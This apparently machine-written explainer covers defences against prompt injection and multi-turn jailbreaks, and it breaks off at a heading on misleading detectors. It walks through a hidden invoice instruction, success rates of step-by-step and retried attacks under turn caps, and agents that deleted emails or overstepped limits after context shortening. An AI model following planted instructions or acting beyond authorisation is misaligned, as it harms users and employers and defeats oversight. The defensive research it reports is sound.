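# Limiting memory, token flow and actions to resist prompt injection and manipulation

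## What do these guardrails restrict, and which attacks are they meant to stop?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants. Someone writes text that leads the model reading it to act against the wishes of the people who run or use the system. A guardrail is any restriction on what such a system may remember, what and how much text it may receive or produce, where that text may go, or which actions it may take. Developers use guardrails to make these attacks fail more often, or to limit the damage when they succeed.

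The harm from a successful attack depends mostly on what the system can do. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools until a task is done. An attacker who manipulates an agent can make it delete files or send money, while a manipulated chatbot produces bad text. The most capable agents now carry out long sequences of actions on their own, query outside services and keep memory across sessions, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

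### How an agent reads and acts

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. Developers usually open it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The user's request follows.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, set out the agent's loop formally. In plain words it runs like this:

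1. The model reads the context: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It decides what to do next, and either stops or writes a tool call, which is a request that software carry out an action such as reading a file or sending a message.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns a result.
4. The software appends the call and its result to the context, and the model reads the whole thing again.

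In slightly simplified notation, the context after round *k* is c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ (a_k, y_k), where a_k is the action, y_k is its result and ⊕ means "append". This growing context is the agent's working memory during one task. Nothing is ever removed from it, so an email the agent opened in round two is still there in round nine, along with whatever its sender put in it. Wen and colleagues call this persistence, and it gives a planted instruction another chance to work at every later decision.

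In this loop, the model only produces text. Other software reads the files and sends the messages, and it can reject the model's requests.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

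Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares prompt injection to a problem databases once had. Early web applications built their database queries by pasting a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, the language that databases use. Visitors soon learned to type input that the database would run as a command. Developers solved this by giving the database a fixed command with placeholders and supplying the input separately, so that no input could alter the command. An ordinary language model has no equivalent way to receive data separately from instructions.

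Developers mark the source of each stretch of text and train models to give the system prompt priority over everything else. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because it relies on habits the model learned in training. Red Hat puts the best test result for one such training method at around 95%, or about one failure in twenty. In a newer technique, the application decides which tokens are data, and each of those tokens is marked by a fixed change to the model's internal representation of it. Red Hat considers this technique promising but not yet perfect.

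Even perfect labels would leave some of the difficulty. An invoice contains sentences that read like orders, such as "pay by the 30th" or "use the account below", and an assistant that handles invoices has to act on some of them. Whether a sentence is useful information or an illegitimate command depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the wording often doesn't reveal either. Writing about a deployed mail and document assistant in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

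### Two kinds of attacker

In direct manipulation, the attacker is the user, who tries to talk the model into breaking its rules. One message is sometimes enough, but the user may also work over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), asking for a little more each time so that every request looks like a small step from what the model has already agreed to. The earlier replies stay in the context window, and the model continues from them. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early toolkit for controlling chatbots, already treated keeping a model on track over multiple turns as a serious challenge. The victim is usually the organisation that runs the system or another person whom the output harms.

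In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The user has done nothing wrong and is generally the victim, often together with an employer. Wen and colleagues give three reasons why this can do more harm than direct manipulation: a user can trigger the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something, agents often have powerful tools, and an attacker can plant the same text in many pages or documents to reach many agents without interacting with any of them directly.

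Debenedetti and colleagues call both manipulation by the user and attacks hidden in outside content "prompt injection", and label them "direct" and "indirect". Google calls the user's version jailbreaking. The distinction matters because it determines which text to distrust. An operator guarding against direct manipulation has to distrust the user's own messages, whereas a system guarding against indirect injection can trust only the user's request and has to suspect everything fetched from outside. A cap on the number of turns might slow down a patient user, but it does nothing to stop a single poisoned email that arrives in the first minute.

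### Three restrictions, and two ways to impose them

Developers can restrict two kinds of memory. Working memory is the context window during one task, and developers can keep material out of it or clear it. Stored memory is information saved outside the context window and brought back in later sessions. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that models don't keep track of past conversations by themselves. Developers therefore add a separate module for this, which they can also disable or purge.

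Restrictions on token flow cover quantity and direction. A system can cap the length of an input or the number of requests per hour. It can also control which parts of the system a piece of untrusted text reaches and what that text may influence there. These two kinds of restriction serve quite different purposes. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, matches security controls to threats. Its tables pair limits on the number of requests with denial of service (swamping a system until it stops working), but not with prompt injection.

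Restrictions on actions limit what a tool call can do. Red Hat lists the usual forms: a fixed list of permitted tools, checks on the values the model passes to them, credentials that cover only what the task needs, and a confirmation step before any risky action.

A developer can impose most of these restrictions in either of two ways. An instructed rule is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never pay more than 5,000 euros without approval", and it works only if the model obeys it. An enforced rule is part of ordinary software outside the model, an approach Red Hat sums up as "the model is never the authority". For example, the payment program rejects any unapproved transfer above 5,000 euros whatever the model writes, even if someone has fooled it.

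Some writers use "behavioural guardrail" only for instructions and similar guidance. NHIMG's *Behavioral Guardrail* defines it as a prompt, policy or model instruction meant to steer an agent away from unsafe actions. It adds that such a guardrail does not enforce permissions, so where access controls are weak, the guardrail may warn against a harmful action that the system carries out anyway. *AI Guardrails Demystified* says more bluntly that relying on such guardrails as the main control for a working agent creates "a security system out of persuasion". The wider sense of "guardrail" covers both an instruction in a prompt and a check in a payment program, so that the two can be compared.

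Filters are partly enforced and partly dependent on a model's judgment. Many products run a second model that inspects incoming or outgoing text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Ordinary software ensures that the check always runs, but a language model decides the result, and an attacker who can mislead one model may be able to mislead two. Red Hat uses "guardrails" to mean specifically these filters, so its case against guardrails doesn't apply to enforced rules in general.

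### A mail assistant and one bad invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a mail assistant to summarise this week's invoices and prepare the payments. The assistant can search the inbox, open messages, look up suppliers, draft payments and save notes for next time. Eleven of the twelve invoices are genuine. The twelfth message looks ordinary to a person, but it contains a hidden instruction for an AI to replace a supplier's bank details.

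Criminals have already tried something close to this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained a hidden block instructing the summarising AI to add a false priority action changing a vendor's payment details. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October 2026. Its messages went mostly to financial controllers, carried invoices for around $88,000, and combined a familiar fraud aimed at people with a hidden instruction aimed at email agents.

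The bookkeeper's request passes through several points at which a restriction could intervene.

| Step | What the assistant does | What a restriction could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads notes from earlier sessions | Memory: load only notes that the bookkeeper has approved |
| 2 | Opens the twelve messages | Token flow: strip invisible text and cap the length of each message |
| 3 | Adds their contents to the context | Memory: admit only supplier, amount, due date and account number, and keep the raw email out |
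| 4 | Writes the summary and chooses the next tool call | Token flow: let email text fill in the summary but not decide which tool runs |
| 5 | Drafts the payments | Actions: accept only accounts on the approved supplier list, and require the bookkeeper's confirmation |
| 6 | Saves notes for next week | Memory: save nothing that came from an outside sender |

Which of these restrictions would help depends on what the attacker wants the planted text to achieve. Wen and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of an injection. In control-flow manipulation, the agent calls a tool it had no reason to call, for instance to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The restriction at step 4 addresses that case directly. In data-flow manipulation, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong values. For instance, it drafts the payment the bookkeeper asked for but enters the attacker's account as the recipient.

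Data-flow manipulation is harder to stop early, because the rule at step 3 accepts any well-formed account number, including a false one. The approved supplier list at step 5 would catch the false number, but maintaining the list adds some work whenever the company takes on a new supplier or an existing one really does change banks. According to Mascellino, Barracuda recommends combining several of these points, by stripping hidden text before the AI sees it and requiring human approval for payments and vendor changes. The company adds that no single control would stop every variation.

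The same assistant can also face direct manipulation. A dishonest bookkeeper might spend twenty turns persuading it that an approval limit doesn't apply to a payment. In this case the company is the victim. Stripping hidden text from emails would be useless, and so would the confirmation at step 5, since the bookkeeper would be the one confirming. A limit in the payment program that only a second person can lift would still hold.

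### How common are injection attempts?

The best count of prompt injections so far comes from a study of the public web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. This is probably an undercount, because the search looked for 3,963 known phrasings and would miss instructions worded in new ways.

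Site operators had written about 80% of the injections, and most weren't attempts at theft. Common purposes included keeping AI systems away from content, exposing automated visitors and promoting the site's reputation. "Attacker" is therefore sometimes too harsh a word for a publisher who doesn't want a machine reading the page. Google's April 2026 sweep of the web also found mostly unsophisticated pranks, experiments and search-engine tricks, though detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

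Neither count covers email, where the mail assistant works, and the evidence there is thinner. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for hidden injections in email, but it mainly caught ordinary phishing that used the same invisible characters to get past spam filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime Security report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had been seeing were meant to trick AI security tools into classifying a message as harmless. Assistants like the bookkeeper's were rarely the target, at least as of June 2026.

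### How researchers measure a defence

Researchers compare defences using staged attacks because real incidents are too rare and too poorly recorded. The most widely used test for indirect injection is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings, each with working tools and realistic invented data.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
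|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The test pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there, so the last column is the product of the two before it. One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill, and one of the attacker's goals is to move as much money as possible to the attacker's account, so the benchmark already includes a case much like the mail assistant's. The planted text appears where an outsider could realistically have put it, such as the body of an email.

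Each run produces three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. Ordinary code decides each result by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether money moved or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

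Security and usefulness need to be measured together, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a benign utility of zero. A low attack success rate can also reflect a lack of ability. In the first tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weak models fell for the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. AgentDojo therefore also checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes. That paper counts over 900 combinations of tasks and attacker goals in AgentDojo, compared with the original 629, so percentages from different papers may not be based on the same cases. With 629 combinations, an attack success rate of 1% means about six successful attacks.

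A low rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. It is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, but much harder to stop an adaptive attack, one that somebody has designed or refined with knowledge of the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore built AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and they sometimes count a case as a failure if any attack in a collection succeeds.

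Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and more open-ended, and they include helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't score well by ignoring everything third parties write. To test cases where the user is the attacker, *StepGuard* uses AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious multi-step tasks that a safe agent should refuse. Refusing an openly malicious request doesn't show that an agent would resist a user who works up to it in small steps over twenty turns.

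## Does a shorter conversation stop step-by-step manipulation?

A shorter conversation makes step-by-step manipulation harder, because the manipulation builds on the model's earlier replies. But in experiments from 2026, attackers often succeeded within five turns, and a user who fails can usually start a new conversation.

### What the model sees under each limit

Developers shorten conversations in three ways that are easy to confuse. A turn cap ends the conversation after a fixed number of turns. A forced reset clears the context window but lets the user continue. A sliding window also lets the conversation continue, but gives the model only the latest turns each time it answers.

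Suppose the dishonest bookkeeper has spent seven messages trying to persuade the payment assistant to waive an approval limit and now wants to send an eighth.

| Limit | Can the bookkeeper send the eighth message? | Earlier turns the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Yes | 1 to 7 |
| Cap of five turns | No, the conversation ended after turn 5 | None, as there is no eighth turn |
| Reset after every five turns | Yes | 6 and 7 |
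| Sliding window of five turns | Yes | 3 to 7 |

Under a cap, the model sees the whole build-up until the conversation closes, so the cap does not stop an attack that works by turn 5. A reset removes the build-up all at once, including any concession the bookkeeper won at turn 5. A sliding window removes it gradually. If the assistant agreed at turn 2 that the limit is "only a guideline", that reply is out of view by turn 8, but the model still reads turns 3 to 7, which may repeat or assume the same point.

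A cap on conversation length usually leads to a reset, because the user can start a new conversation, which the model begins with no history.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

The best-known turn cap dates from February 2023, when Microsoft limited Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". After five turns, the chatbot prompted the user to start a new topic and the software cleared the context, so the cap also involved a reset.

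Microsoft had earlier linked the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. It said Bing could then become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into unhelpful answers or the wrong tone, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. The word "provoked" suggests that some users were pushing the chatbot on purpose. But Microsoft gave confusion, not security, as its reason for the cap, so the episode is poor evidence of how well a cap resists someone trying to get around it.

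Bing's chat cap provides more evidence about the drawbacks for users. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media and quotes the Bing team's intention to bring back longer chats. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that the company raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day five days after it began. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

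Each of those pairs of limits allowed ten full-length sessions a day, so a user whose session had closed could start over at least nine times before the daily limit applied.

### Does success rise with the number of turns?

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 harmful requests. To see whether length matters, they grouped the scripts by length and had another program write single-message attacks for the same requests. The scripted conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap widened as the number of turns rose from two to six. Six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8%, with the largest gains in some of the categories where single messages had done worst.

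But the two formats differed in more than length. Different programs wrote the conversations and the single messages. Song and colleagues also chose most of the conversations because those had already worked against a panel of models, which favored the longer format.

A smaller test in the same paper goes past six turns. It used 50 new harmful requests, first in their original single-message form and then as conversations of two lengths. These are the attack success rates on three small models:

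| Model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The average rises from 10.0% for a single message to 17.5% for two to six turns, then falls to 16.5% for seven to ten. Based on these figures, a cap of six turns would have sacrificed a lot of usefulness for almost no security. But the test may understate the risk of long conversations, because the program that wrote the scripts was trained mostly on two to six turns, and its longer scripts strayed further from the original request.

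Some attackers don't need many turns. *PsychJail* (2026) reports on an automated attacker whose developers rewarded it for succeeding early. A five-turn cap would hardly ever have interrupted it. Across four models, its successful attacks took a median of one turn and a mean of between 1.20 and 1.37. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it had succeeded on 67.2% of 543 test requests after one turn, 78.3% after two and 79.7% after three.

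*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attack methods against four models, using 159 harmful requests and aiming to hold conditions fixed. One of those conditions was a maximum of five turns, so the results can't show whether five turns are safer than ten. They do show how often attackers succeed within five turns, and how much it matters whether an attacker can retry or start again.

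An attacker in these tests could replace a failed message and try again at the same point in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted exchanges, meaning every message the model answered, separately from turns. The generous setting allowed each method up to 50 exchanges, and methods designed to restart could do so. The restricted setting allowed 10 exchanges and no restarts.

The two methods that normally restart with a new plan lost between 16 and 36 percentage points in the restricted setting, depending on the model. On GPT-5, one of them fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. A third method, which can repeatedly step back within a conversation, lost between 12 and 35 points. The other two barely depended on the extra attempts, and their results ranged from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5.

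Several things changed between the two settings, so restarts can't explain all of the difference. But one of the restarting methods was allowed three retries per turn in both settings, and it still lost 16 to 31 points. That loss must come from fewer fresh starts and fewer exchanges in total. This makes the number of times someone can start over at least as interesting to a defender as the length of each conversation.

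Attacks limited to five turns often succeeded, even when Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. By this stricter measure, the best method had a success rate of 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B, 45.9% on Llama 3 8B and 25.2% on GPT-5. A product that counted every replaced message as a turn would have stopped some of these attempts sooner.

Another test covered 21 models, again with five turns and no restarts but with up to 20 exchanges. A combined method succeeded on 18.2% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99.4% against Ministral 3 8B, so the risk under the same cap can evidently vary widely between models.

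All these percentages depend heavily on the judge. One method's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Song and colleagues compared two automated judges with human ratings of one model's answers. One judge agreed with the humans 77% of the time, the other only 13%. Comparisons between results scored by the same judge are more trustworthy than any of the absolute figures.

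### How much of the earlier conversation does an attack need?

A cap limits how long the build-up can get. Resets and windows remove some of it, and their value depends on how much an attack relies on the build-up. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an attack on Llama 3 8B that succeeded on 94% of 100 harmful requests, using conversations of up to seven turns. They then tested the extreme case, a reset after every turn, by removing the conversation history so that the model processed each message as if it were the first.

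Removing the history lowered the attack success rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other component did, so the history clearly matters. But about 70% of attacks still worked without it, whether the 25.5% means percentage points or a proportion.

Li and colleagues also approximated a sliding window by keeping only the last one or two parts of the history and leaving the final request unchanged. Both versions made the model less compliant, but keeping two parts reduced compliance more than keeping one, so a shorter window isn't necessarily safer.

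A more direct measurement came in October 2026. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took conversations in which an automated attacker had already succeeded and asked how many of the user's earlier messages had really been necessary. They dropped messages from the beginning, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that still gets the same result, within a small tolerance. In symbols, for a conversation of *j* user messages:

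H = the smallest *k* for which (score from the last *k* messages alone) ≥ (original score) − ε

Here the score measures how far the model complied, and ε is the tolerance. Dividing H by *j* gives a ratio that can be compared across conversations of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means every message was needed.

In the largest sample, 111 successful five-turn conversations, the average ratio was 0.51, meaning that about two and a half of the five messages were enough. The average was around 0.5 to 0.6 with both attackers for conversations of three or more turns. For two-turn conversations, it was 0.73 with one attacker and 0.68 with the other. Since a two-turn conversation can only score 0.5 or 1, more than half of those attacks must have worked with the last message alone.

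Wei and colleagues distinguish repeating an attack from discovering it. The attacker may have learned from the early messages how the model responds, and so what to ask later, even if the later messages, once written, work without them.

They didn't test caps or windows, but their result suggests that a limit of a few turns makes a working attack harder to find, because the attacker has less room to explore and adjust. The limit may not block an attack that somebody has already found. If the last two or three messages are enough, they fit inside a five-turn cap, and a three-turn window would show the model all of them. An attacker could also explore on a system with no limit and bring only the final messages to the limited one, although an attack found on one model won't always work on another.

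The study covers conversations of at most five turns, so its results may not apply to much longer ones. If the ratio stayed near one half, a twenty-turn manipulation would need about ten messages, and a five-turn cap would stop it. But the ratio might fall as conversations get longer, and the cap would then stop much less. A turn cap also doesn't limit what a single message contains, so an attacker could still send a long prompt filled with examples.

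### What a sliding window removes besides the attack

Old turns can contain refusals as well as groundwork for an attack, and the refusals seem to help the model resist. When Li and colleagues inserted a refusal into the history, the model became less likely to comply with the final request, and the effect was strongest when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced its opening. A window that drops a refusal may therefore make the next attempt easier, though this is also an inference, because the experiment added refusals and didn't test dropping them. A detector that reads the whole conversation would need a separate copy of whatever the window drops.

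Old turns can also contain the user's own rules. An honest bookkeeper might begin with "don't pay anything until I've seen the draft" and expect that rule to keep applying. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions of this kind in the first message of records about 100,000 tokens long, then kept only the five most recent turns. None of the instructions survived. Of the rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, 17.5% survived, partly because the agent had sometimes repeated the rule while working.

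The consequences can be serious when the system can act. In another experiment, which involved no attack, Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The software later replaced the long history with a summary. This shortens the history differently from a window, but it can also lose a rule. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule.

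Shortening a conversation does harm when it removes the limits on what the agent is authorised to do. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped those limits in 0% of runs when the shortened history kept them and 87% when it omitted them. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the rules by extracting them into a separate list and adding it back after shortening. A developer who uses a sliding window can similarly keep the system prompt and the user's standing rules outside the window. These rules are still only instructions to the model, though, whereas a limit enforced by the payment program doesn't depend on what is left in the context window.

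### What a reset leaves in place

A reset clears the model's working memory, but the user still remembers what worked. The dishonest bookkeeper can open a new conversation, skip the arguments that failed and begin with the one that nearly succeeded.

Repeating an attempt can be enough to make it succeed, because a model doesn't give the same answer every time. When Song and colleagues allowed up to ten tries with each scripted conversation instead of one, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.2% to 93.8%, according to one of their judges. On GPT-4.1-mini it rose from 74.8% to 88.4%.

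An operator can make resets more effective by limiting how often the same person may start again. How much this helps seems to depend on the model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varied the number of attempts an automated attacker could make at each of 50 harmful requests. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded on 100% of the requests against one small model and 96% against a larger one, and allowing twenty added very little. More robust models took more attempts to break, so a limit protected them better. The limit has to carry over from one session to the next, as Bing's daily cap did, and it is weak if people can easily open new accounts.

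Turn caps do even less against indirect prompt injection, which, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out, can hijack a model without the attacker taking a turn. They also don't limit how much the model reads within a turn. When the honest bookkeeper asks the mail assistant to go through this week's invoices, that is one turn, however many messages the assistant opens. The research agents' records that Wang and colleagues used averaged about 310 steps and 100,000 tokens, all following from one user message, so a five-turn cap would never have applied.

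A reset clears a planted instruction from working memory, which helps if the agent has no reason to open the same document again. But the poisoned invoice is still in the inbox, so if the bookkeeper starts a new session and repeats the request, the assistant opens the invoice and reads the instruction again.

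## Why does a detector need to remember what the model should forget?

A detector needs earlier messages because harm spread over several steps may not be visible in any one of them. The model doing the work is often safer without them, since a planted instruction or an earlier concession can influence every later decision. One solution is to keep the model's memory short or clear it often, while the detector keeps its own record. In tests, such detectors have caught many attacks that ordinary filters missed, but attackers can mislead them too, and a record of one session contains no information about the next.

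### What a single step doesn't show

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tool calls. A user asks an office assistant to find a strategy document, look up a contact, and email the document to that person. Each request is routine. But the first result shows that the document is confidential, and the second shows that the contact works for another company, so the third call would send a confidential document to an outsider. A filter that reads only the last call can't distinguish it from an ordinary email with an attachment. If the operator also uses a sliding window, the "confidential" label may have dropped out of the window by the third call.

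*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found the same weakness. Detectors that read one prompt at a time missed harmful tasks when attackers split them into pieces.

An ordinary filter can miss an attack spread over several turns even when it sees the whole conversation. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the safety filter Llama Guard the full history of conversations containing such attacks, and it missed 99.8% of them. Developers design these filters mainly to classify single messages, so a detector also has to learn which earlier details matter.

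### How Shadow Memory works

The system that Wang and colleagues built, ShadowMem, takes its name from the "shadow stack". This is a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to, which the computer checks before each jump in case an attacker has altered the originals. ShadowMem keeps a security record beside the agent's working memory and checks it before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it.
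2. A memory manager reads the old record together with the agent's last action, its result and any new message from the user. It then writes a new record that replaces the old one.
3. A judge reads the new record and the proposed call, but not the raw conversation. It approves or rejects the call and gives a reason.
4. If the judge approves, the software carries out the call. If not, the run stops and a human operator receives the reason.

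The detector updates its record *m* with the latest step *s*, using m_t = M(m_(t−1), s_(t−1)). It then evaluates the proposed action *a* against that record and returns a decision *d* and a reason *e*, using (d_t, e_t) = J(a_t | m_t).

The memory manager is instructed to record what the user wants, who and what the action involves, any red flags, and any resemblance to known attacks. It leaves out anything irrelevant to security, such as most of the text of a web page. Training penalised records longer than 2,500 characters. If a judge reread the full history at every turn, the total text it processed would grow with the square of the number of turns, whereas with a short record the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

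One small model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the judge and the memory manager. Wang and colleagues trained it by rewarding the judge for correct decisions and the memory manager for records that led to them. The memory manager's main reward at turn *t* was the sum of γ^(k−t) over every turn *k*, from *t* onward, in which the judge decided correctly. With γ above zero, the memory manager earns some credit for noting a detail that matters only several turns later.

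ShadowMem's experiments show how well a detector can work from a short record. They don't test a detector that keeps a record of what the agent has forgotten, because ShadowMem doesn't shorten the agent's own memory.

### One attack, step by step

In a trace from AgentDojo, the user asks the agent to read a web page. The page contains a news report and a planted message disguised as one from the user.

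| Step | What the agent proposes | What the record notes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the page | The user wants to read it; no red flags | Approve |
| 2 | Search a colleague's inbox for a permission code | The code has nothing to do with reading the page | Reject |
| 3 | Open a supposed policy page | The policy is fabricated and supports the earlier demand | Reject |
| 4 | Send another colleague a phishing link | The attack has moved from reading data to sending a link | Reject |
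| 5 | Open the original page again | The user still wants to read it | Approve |

In normal use the run would end at step 2. Wang and colleagues let it continue to show the whole attack.

Step 2 didn't really require a long memory. Anyone who knew the user's request could see that it didn't call for searching a colleague's inbox. The email example depends much more on earlier results. Experiments that removed parts of the record fit this difference. Against injections, leaving out the user's intent raised the average attack success rate from 0.7% to 7.5%, while leaving out known attack patterns raised it only to 1.4%. Against manipulation by the user, the attack patterns mattered more. Leaving them out raised the rate from 8.3% to 20.8%, compared with 12.5% when the user's intent was left out. For injections, Wang and colleagues even set γ to zero in training, which gave the memory manager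 no credit for later turns.

The trace also contains an attribution error. By step 5, the record described the demand for a code as a false claim by the user, although it came from the web page. The judge still made the right decision.

### How well did it work?

Wang and colleagues tested injections in AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings on three agents, built on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. They chose these models partly because they are relatively easy to attack. The hardest of the five attacks repeatedly planted instructions and adapted them as the task went on. The table shows averages over the three agents, and the token figures are also averaged over all five attacks.

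| Defence | Method | Benign utility | Success of the repeated attack | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.8% | 94.7% | 0 |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 74.8% | 93.4% | 700 |
| Repeated prompt | Restates the user's request after each tool result | 80.2% | 80.4% | 8,700 |
| MELON | Re-runs the agent with the user's request masked and compares actions | 69.4% | 45.8% | 3,800 |
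| PI-Detector | Classifies tool results | 26.1% | 18.5% | 800 |
| IPIGuard | Uses another model to suppress injections | 69.4% | 1.8% | 5,300 |
| ShadowMem | Judges actions using a security record | 73.0% | 0.0% | 3,100 |

ShadowMem had the best combination of security and usefulness, but it had trained on examples of the same attacks in the same settings. When Wang and colleagues removed the repeated attack from its training, that attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and benign utility was 66.7%. On those figures, it has no clear advantage over IPIGuard. ShadowMem added a modest delay of about 6 seconds per task on ten long tasks, compared with 4 for MELON and 7 for IPIGuard.

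In the tests of manipulation by the user, the agent ran on GPT-5.1 and the attacks were chains of innocent-looking tool calls. Wang and colleagues compared ShadowMem with a judge that read the full raw history.

| Detector | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Trained judge, full history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Untrained judge, security record | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7,300 |
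| ShadowMem, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack only because it stopped everything, so the record is of little use until the model has learned to write and read it. The split also left only 18 ordinary tasks for evaluation, so 94.4% means the agent completed 17 of them.

### TurnGate keeps the whole conversation

Some harm needs no tool call, because the attacker wants the model's answers themselves. For these cases, Shen and colleagues built TurnGate, a detector that decides at each turn whether to pass or block the model's reply. It reads the whole conversation so far and the model's unsent reply.

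TurnGate needs the draft because the same questions can be harmless or dangerous depending on how much detail the model gives. Its target is the first turn at which the information in the conversation would be enough for harm:

t* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

Here x_t is everything TurnGate reads at turn *t*, *g* is the harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 when the information would let a capable person carry out that goal. TurnGate should block at the first turn where Suff equals 1, because waiting longer is too late and acting sooner might cut off an innocent conversation.

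Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, including harmless ones with similar vocabulary. On new conversations, it blocked 41.4% of attacks at the right turn and 40.9% too early, and missed 17.7%. It let 83.4% of harmless conversations finish. GPT-5.2, which saw only the user's messages and had no special training, missed 41.2% of attacks and let 64.8% of harmless conversations finish.

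TurnGate did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. When trained on only one of the two fields, it missed between 41% and 50% of attacks in the other. Attackers' success rate also rose from 26% after one round of attempts to just under 68% after five.

Other detectors also carry information from turn to turn. *THRD* (2026) examines how a conversation develops and checks each reply. If a reply might help with later harm, THRD raises the risk score for the next turn. The score takes up almost no space, but the detector still needs the conversation to interpret it.

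### Can an attacker mislead the detector?

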